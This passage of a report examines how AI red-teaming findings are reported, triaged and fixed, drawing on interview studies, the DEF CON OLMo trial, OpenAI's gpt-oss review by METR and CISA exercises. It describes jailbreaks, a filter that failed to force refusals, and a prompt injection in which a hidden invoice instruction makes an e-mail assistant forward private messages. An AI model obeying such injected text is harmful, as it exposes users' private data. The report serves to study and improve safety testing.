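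### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

When a red team finds a fault before release, the developer can fix it and has little reason to announce it. If the red team misses the fault, customers, journalists or victims may expose it. The known cases are therefore selected for failure, and they can't show how often red teams fail. The number that becomes public depends on three things:

public failures = N × (1 − c) × d

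Five public failures could mean that there were 1,000 serious risks, developers caught 95 per cent of them, and one in ten of the missed risks became public (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5). They could also mean that there were 50 serious risks, developers caught half, and one in five of the missed risks became public (50 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5). Developers are doing fairly well only in the first case, but the number of public failures is the same in both.

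Many misses also stay private, sometimes because the developer doesn't know about them. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January incident until August, and Anthropic only looked because a competitor had disclosed something similar. The Next Web points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it. A developer that kept few records and never searched them would have fewer publicly known incidents than Anthropic. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had come forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a wider problem more likely, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of tests each company ran.

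Disclosure can also hurt the company that makes it. In the week that OpenAI published its report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. Zvi argues that companies should not be punished for what they disclose, because they will then disclose less. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own investigation might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

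The cases are better evidence about causes, because one example is enough to show that a bad standard can let a dangerous product pass its test, or that a test can lead to an attack on an uninvolved party. It is harder to judge the people who did not act on a warning. The alert of 27 June stands out because of what happened in July, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its staff had correctly dismissed. If there were hundreds, the decision was an understandable error in a system that produced too many false alarms, but it is much harder to excuse if there were only two or three.

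## What organisations do with red teams and their findings

Incident reports cover the warnings that turned out to matter, so they give little idea of how companies treat their red teams the rest of the time. The best source on that so far is the testers themselves.

### Pressure, checklists and familiarity

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Some worked for technology companies, others for outside testing firms or on government projects, and five were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and few had much standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, the group that defends the system. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

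Red teaming usually came at the end of development. Eleven participants placed it after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it came just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive rework and perhaps a delay. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, because this would "avoid a lot of potential trouble later on". If testers take such a hint, their report will contain few findings, and later readers will think the product was sound.

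Another contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team first got the system to produce fake weather disasters with entertaining details, which the project's leaders liked enough to consider using in promotion. The team then got into the back end and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The weakness was in the architecture, and the blue team couldn't fix it. The leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

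Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. Their second pattern is doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. A government project invited one expert to test its chatbot, and he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms from government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list, and one said their discussions never went beyond the assigned words. An employee of an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would probably target the least compliant company.

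A test that only looks for banned words would pass the hypothetical e-mail assistant that deletes messages, because the assistant can delete a message without using any of those words.

The third pattern is that closeness to developers makes attacks predictable. One participant, a university researcher, said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs along the same lines as those colleagues. This is the weakest of the three findings because it depends largely on that one person's account. Ahmad and colleagues, however, saw an advantage in closeness, because OpenAI's own staff know from early results where a model is likely to fail.

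A manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already described online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed it. If nobody had checked that they had, the instruction kept testers away from the flaws that a real attacker would try first.

In several organisations the same people found faults and worked out how to repair them. This probably speeds up repairs, but it also gives busy testers a reason to find fewer faults. The work can also be distressing, and a team loses experience when people leave it for that reason. Most of the testers' companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said that men who were uncomfortable reviewing pornographic output moved to other work or left, and that managers gradually gave the task to women.

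Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and their own observations at three public red-teaming events. They too found that testing comes late, since the public gets to evaluate only systems that companies have already built. Most of the testing they describe consists of writing prompts, by hand or automatically, and looking for bad answers. Practitioners with red-teaming experience in other fields often objected to calling this red teaming, because prompting leaves out much of what those fields have learned. Singh and colleagues agree and, like Majumdar and colleagues, want red teams to examine the organisation as well.

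Neither study can show how common any of this is. Ren and colleagues found their first participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others, so some of the 17 may have known each other and shared the same complaints. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk, and people under strict confidentiality agreements may refuse. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, a practice that 11 of them described could affect between about 38 and 86 per cent of such workers.

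The interviews also give only the testers' side. The boss who hinted that the blue team should win might say he was trying to keep an argument from escalating. And interviews can't establish that the pressure made a product less safe. They do show that managers sometimes discourage findings, with enough detail to see how this happens without a written order.

### Reporting a flaw

An employee who finds a flaw usually knows whom to tell. An outsider first has to find out who wants the report.

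*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel applied to which flaw. Reporting forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Google's programme defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three, and redirected reports of the fourth. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

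A report may be useless if it doesn't identify exactly which system failed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version and how the person accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. If engineers can't reproduce the failure, they may close the report even though it was correct.

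Some flaws affect several companies' products, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. If a hidden instruction makes e-mail assistants from four developers forward private messages, the tester has to fill in four different forms, and giving up after the first leaves three products exposed. Other findings are legally risky to report. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime, and few of the systems included guidance on what to do instead.

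Longpre and colleagues built an alternative form, also called FLARE-AI, which has six required fields and can send one report to many recipients. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed the problems the researchers pointed out. It is still unknown whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Triage, and disputes over what counts

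In August 2024, the DEF CON conference held a public trial of what happens after someone files a report. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial from the point of view of the people who judged the reports. Over two days, 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports. A panel from the institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

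The panel defined a flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. A report had to show that the behaviour contradicted the documentation, that the evidence supported the claim, and that the problem was significant. Most reports were returned to the testers at the first check. The most common reason was that the tester had shown one example of a known kind of failure without showing that the model failed systematically. Every language model sometimes gives bad answers, so one example may add nothing to what the developer has already admitted.

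The panel at first rejected single prompts. Some participants resented this because they were used to ordinary computer security, where one working attack is enough. In response, the panel offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Testers then produced so many one-off jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by both the early rejections and the end of the $50 payments for jailbreaks. But he had earned some of those payments in between, and he kept going, learned to demonstrate broader failures and made $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. This is a guess about one man, but it suggests that companies that reject reports with a form letter risk losing useful testers.

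Another dispute was about OLMo's intended uses. The organisers had deliberately written documentation that claimed too much, including that the model supported all common uses. A policy researcher showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The institute had ruled out legal advice in a different document, which the participants had not seen. The panel accepted the finding and changed the documentation to exclude legal advice.

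McGregor and colleagues write that this change to the documentation substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat known accidents, such as lawyers filing court papers that cite invented cases. They did not measure the reduction, and it depends on people reading the documentation. The model still gives legal advice as readily as before.

If a rule judges flaws against documentation, a developer can exclude risks that staff have accepted as normal by documenting them. For example, if the developer of the e-mail assistant writes that it "may occasionally delete messages", deleting them in one session in 200 is no longer a flaw. McGregor and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that nobody can show that a model violates its purpose unless the developer has stated that purpose. They suggest that developers list both the uses they permit and those they forbid.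 Stating a maximum rate would also help, because a tester can't prove that a model deletes messages more than "occasionally".

Sorting the reports exposed a fault that the testers could not have seen. OLMo ran with a separate filter, WildGuard, which was supposed to guarantee a refusal whenever it detected a harmful request. Instead, the event's setup sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Many of the reports reflected this error directly or indirectly. A reviewer who dealt with each jailbreak separately might have rejected them all as minor and missed the common cause.

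The panel compares its work to peer review because each report was a small scientific argument. It could consult legal experts, and volunteers helped participants make their case in person. A company with an online form and a few staff has less time for each report, and AI has made reports much easier to send. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the open-source project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026 because it could not keep up with the volume.

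AI could also help with the sorting, but agreement among models is a poor substitute for trying the attack. In one case from *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a report of a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some had been instructed to look for reasons to reject it. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

### Which recommendations OpenAI adopted

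Developers and their reviewers rarely both publish what happened to each recommendation, but OpenAI and its reviewers did for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI can't recall such a model or stop people from retraining it, so before the release the company retrained a copy to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and computer hacking. It first asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, showing them early results from another model, o4-mini. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking their advice into account.

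The three reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on nine of the urgent recommendations and two of the other ten.

METR (2025) published its own count for the 17 recommendations it had made.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
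| Bringing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | none made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as implemented, one more than METR did. The difference may well come from an urgent request that METR considered only partly met. METR had asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy treats it as seriously dangerous. OpenAI listed this as done because it had clarified the criteria in its paper and explained why it used a particular biology test. METR replied that OpenAI still had not published which scores would put a model in the High category. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them.

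Leaving the threshold unspecified mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests. The decision about a new model could therefore depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. Outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell whether a company has moved it. The Challenger commission could trace NASA's shifting limits on O-ring erosion only because the engineers had written the figures down.

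Several of the adopted recommendations clearly improved the evidence. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated how well models did. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. It also created a new test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. None of the models reached the threshold, which was the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI still concluded that gpt-oss-120b fell short of High capability.

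A developer can have good reasons to decline a recommendation, so the adoption rate doesn't measure how well OpenAI behaved. One of the three urgent recommendations it declined was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said it kept the test because no other gave the same information. That seems reasonable, and METR had treated the test as especially important. OpenAI told METR why it had declined each recommendation, but the model card gives reasons only for the three urgent ones, so the public can't assess the other eight refusals.

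The 50 per cent adoption rate covers recommendations about how to test a model. Carrying one out did not make the model safer, so the rate does not show how often findings led to fixes. OpenAI also set the terms in advance. Recommendations were in scope only if they were about catastrophic risk and the company could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Without that time limit, the adoption rate would probably have been lower. METR was not asked whether OpenAI should release the model.

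The published totals don't fit together either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other two reviewers made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. Somebody probably merged or reclassified a few items. A shared numbered list would have avoided the confusion and shown which item the two sides disagreed about.

### Retesting and disclosure

METR judged whether OpenAI had adopted its advice by reading the company's published paper. That was enough to confirm that OpenAI had added a graph or explained an assumption, but it would not be enough to confirm that a safeguard had been fixed, because a developer can block the exact prompt that a red teamer reported and leave a slightly different one working. The person who found the flaw is well placed to try variations because they already know what almost worked.

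Participants at DEF CON could not retest updated versions of OLMo and WildGuard, because the event lasted two days and a model takes months to train. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions to benefit from the participants' reports.

Companies have reasons to keep findings private, at least for a while. McGregor and colleagues point out that publishing a flaw helps customers avoid it but also helps attackers exploit it before there is a patch. The risk is smaller once the developer has fixed the flaw, yet findings often stay private anyway, as the results of the Arlington exercise did. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for what it wrote about gpt-oss. METR did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft. It had used the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to the request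 for clear criteria, the item on which the two disagreed.

Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined allow some form of public disclosure. Even so, a finding may go unpublished if the person who reported it has moved on by the time the developer replies. A finding that has already been published can also be hard to handle, because attackers may have read the details and the developer needs to know that immediately. Only two of the systems included a question about prior publication.

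### Longer records from computer security

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) attacks the networks of organisations that ask it to, then publishes lessons without naming the organisations. In November 2024, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* described an exercise at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The organisation's security staff had identified a vulnerability, but its leaders gave it a low priority. CISA concluded that the leaders had misjudged both how likely an attacker was to exploit the vulnerability and how much harm this would do.

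The staff had done what a red team is supposed to do, and the leaders knew about the problem but misjudged how much it mattered. They may have had other urgent repairs and a limited budget, and a published lesson from one exercise can't show how many of their similar decisions were sound. Still, the case suggests that getting a finding to somebody senior enough is not always sufficient.

CISA's team broke in through a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. According to The Stack's *CISA hacked CNI through forgotten web shell from previous engagement*, an outside company had left it there during an earlier security assessment. A retest soon after that assessment would have had a good chance of finding it.

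In another type of CISA exercise, called SILENTSHIELD, the red team stays involved after the attack. The team first imitates a hostile state's hackers for a long period without warning the defenders, and measures how long it can remain in the network. It then works directly with the organisation, so staff who have missed the intrusion for months can learn from the team what they overlooked. A developer could do the same by paying an external red team to stay for the repairs after it delivers its report.

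Britain's financial regulators have the longest run of published findings. Since 2014 they have used the CBEST programme, in which testers imitate real attacks on the live systems of important banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Bank of England says the programme is meant to get firms to repair weaknesses as well as identify them. The regulators used to share the results only with the firms that took part, according to the law firm Linklaters, but now publish a yearly summary for the whole sector.

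Basic weaknesses keep turning up in these summaries. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* noted that, after ten years of the programme, the 2024 edition still reported gaps in firms' fundamental defences. In the next edition, which drew on 13 assessments, the Bank of England warned that quick repairs often leave the underlying problem in place. Its examples of underlying problems included poor records of what equipment a firm owns, weak control over who can log in, and too little supervision of suppliers. These can produce the same kind of vulnerability again after the firm has fixed the one the testers used.

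Each year's summary combines a different set of firms, so a repeated theme does not prove that any single firm failed to fix a problem. One bank could fix everything, and another bank with the same problem could appear in the next report. Attackers also improve, so a defence that was adequate in 2015 may count as a gap ten years later. Following the same firms through two or more rounds of testing would help show which explanation is right, but the published summaries don't track individual firms.

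An AI developer can fix the failure a red team reports without fixing its cause. If a red team hides an instruction in an invoice and gets an e-mail assistant to forward private messages, the developer can train the assistant to ignore such invoices. But if the assistant still treats text from strangers as possible instructions, next year's testers will find the same weakness in calendar invitations. A developer that counts closed reports would record both repairs as successes even though the cause remains.

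### What makes a repair more likely

The interviews, the DEF CON trial and the security records suggest some of the same working arrangements. Much of the support for them is professional judgement, and none of these sources compared organisations that used an arrangement with similar ones that did not.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early and continuing it throughout development, because changes are easier to make before the design is fixed. Testers' accounts support this reasoning, since the worst reactions followed findings that would have been difficult to act on. The gpt-oss review is a documented case in which a deadline limited what reviewers could ask for. These cases are evidence that late red teaming causes problems, but nobody has measured how many more faults a company fixes when it starts earlier. Early testing also can't replace testing the finished product.

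The evidence for a reporting line outside the product team is somewhat stronger. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, the managers who discouraged findings were often the people who would have had to deal with the consequences. The Gujarat experiment also supports this, although it did not test reporting lines by themselves. METR's recommendations on gpt-oss went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as well as to the researchers who had designed the method, so the researchers could not simply ignore them.

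The CISA case shows the limit of this arrangement, because the leaders there were already outside the security team and still made the wrong decision. It would have helped to require them to write down why they were accepting the risk and what evidence would change their minds, so that someone could review the reasoning before an attacker tested it. CISA's lesson does not include a trial of this advice.

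The case for giving each finding a named owner rests almost entirely on practitioners' advice. Feffer and colleagues ask who is responsible for each repair, and it is hard to find anyone who disagrees. The DEF CON trial suggests that the owner's authority matters. The panel could change OLMo's documentation, and did so during the event, but it could not retrain the model, so reports that called for retraining had to wait for a future version. An owner without the authority to make a repair may only be someone to blame when it isn't made, so each finding's owner should be someone who controls the relevant budget or code.

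The evidence for having the original finder retest a fix is direct but limited. METR's check of the gpt-oss recommendations revealed a disagreement that did not show in OpenAI's own count, and its questions about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report led to corrections that METR could then read. The repeat readings in Gujarat are good evidence for checking an inspector's work, but not for checking repairs. These examples involve documents or pollution readings, not repaired AI systems. Developers could easily record how many of their closed findings the original tester can reopen, which would show whether a second attack on a repaired system finds enough surviving faults to justify its cost.

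When the finder and the owner disagree, as METR and OpenAI did about the criteria for High capability, someone who worked on neither the attack nor the repair should decide whether to close the finding, using a standard both sides agreed on before the retest. The finder may not be impartial, because testers become attached to their own discoveries and a contractor paid for follow-up work has a reason to say the repair is incomplete.
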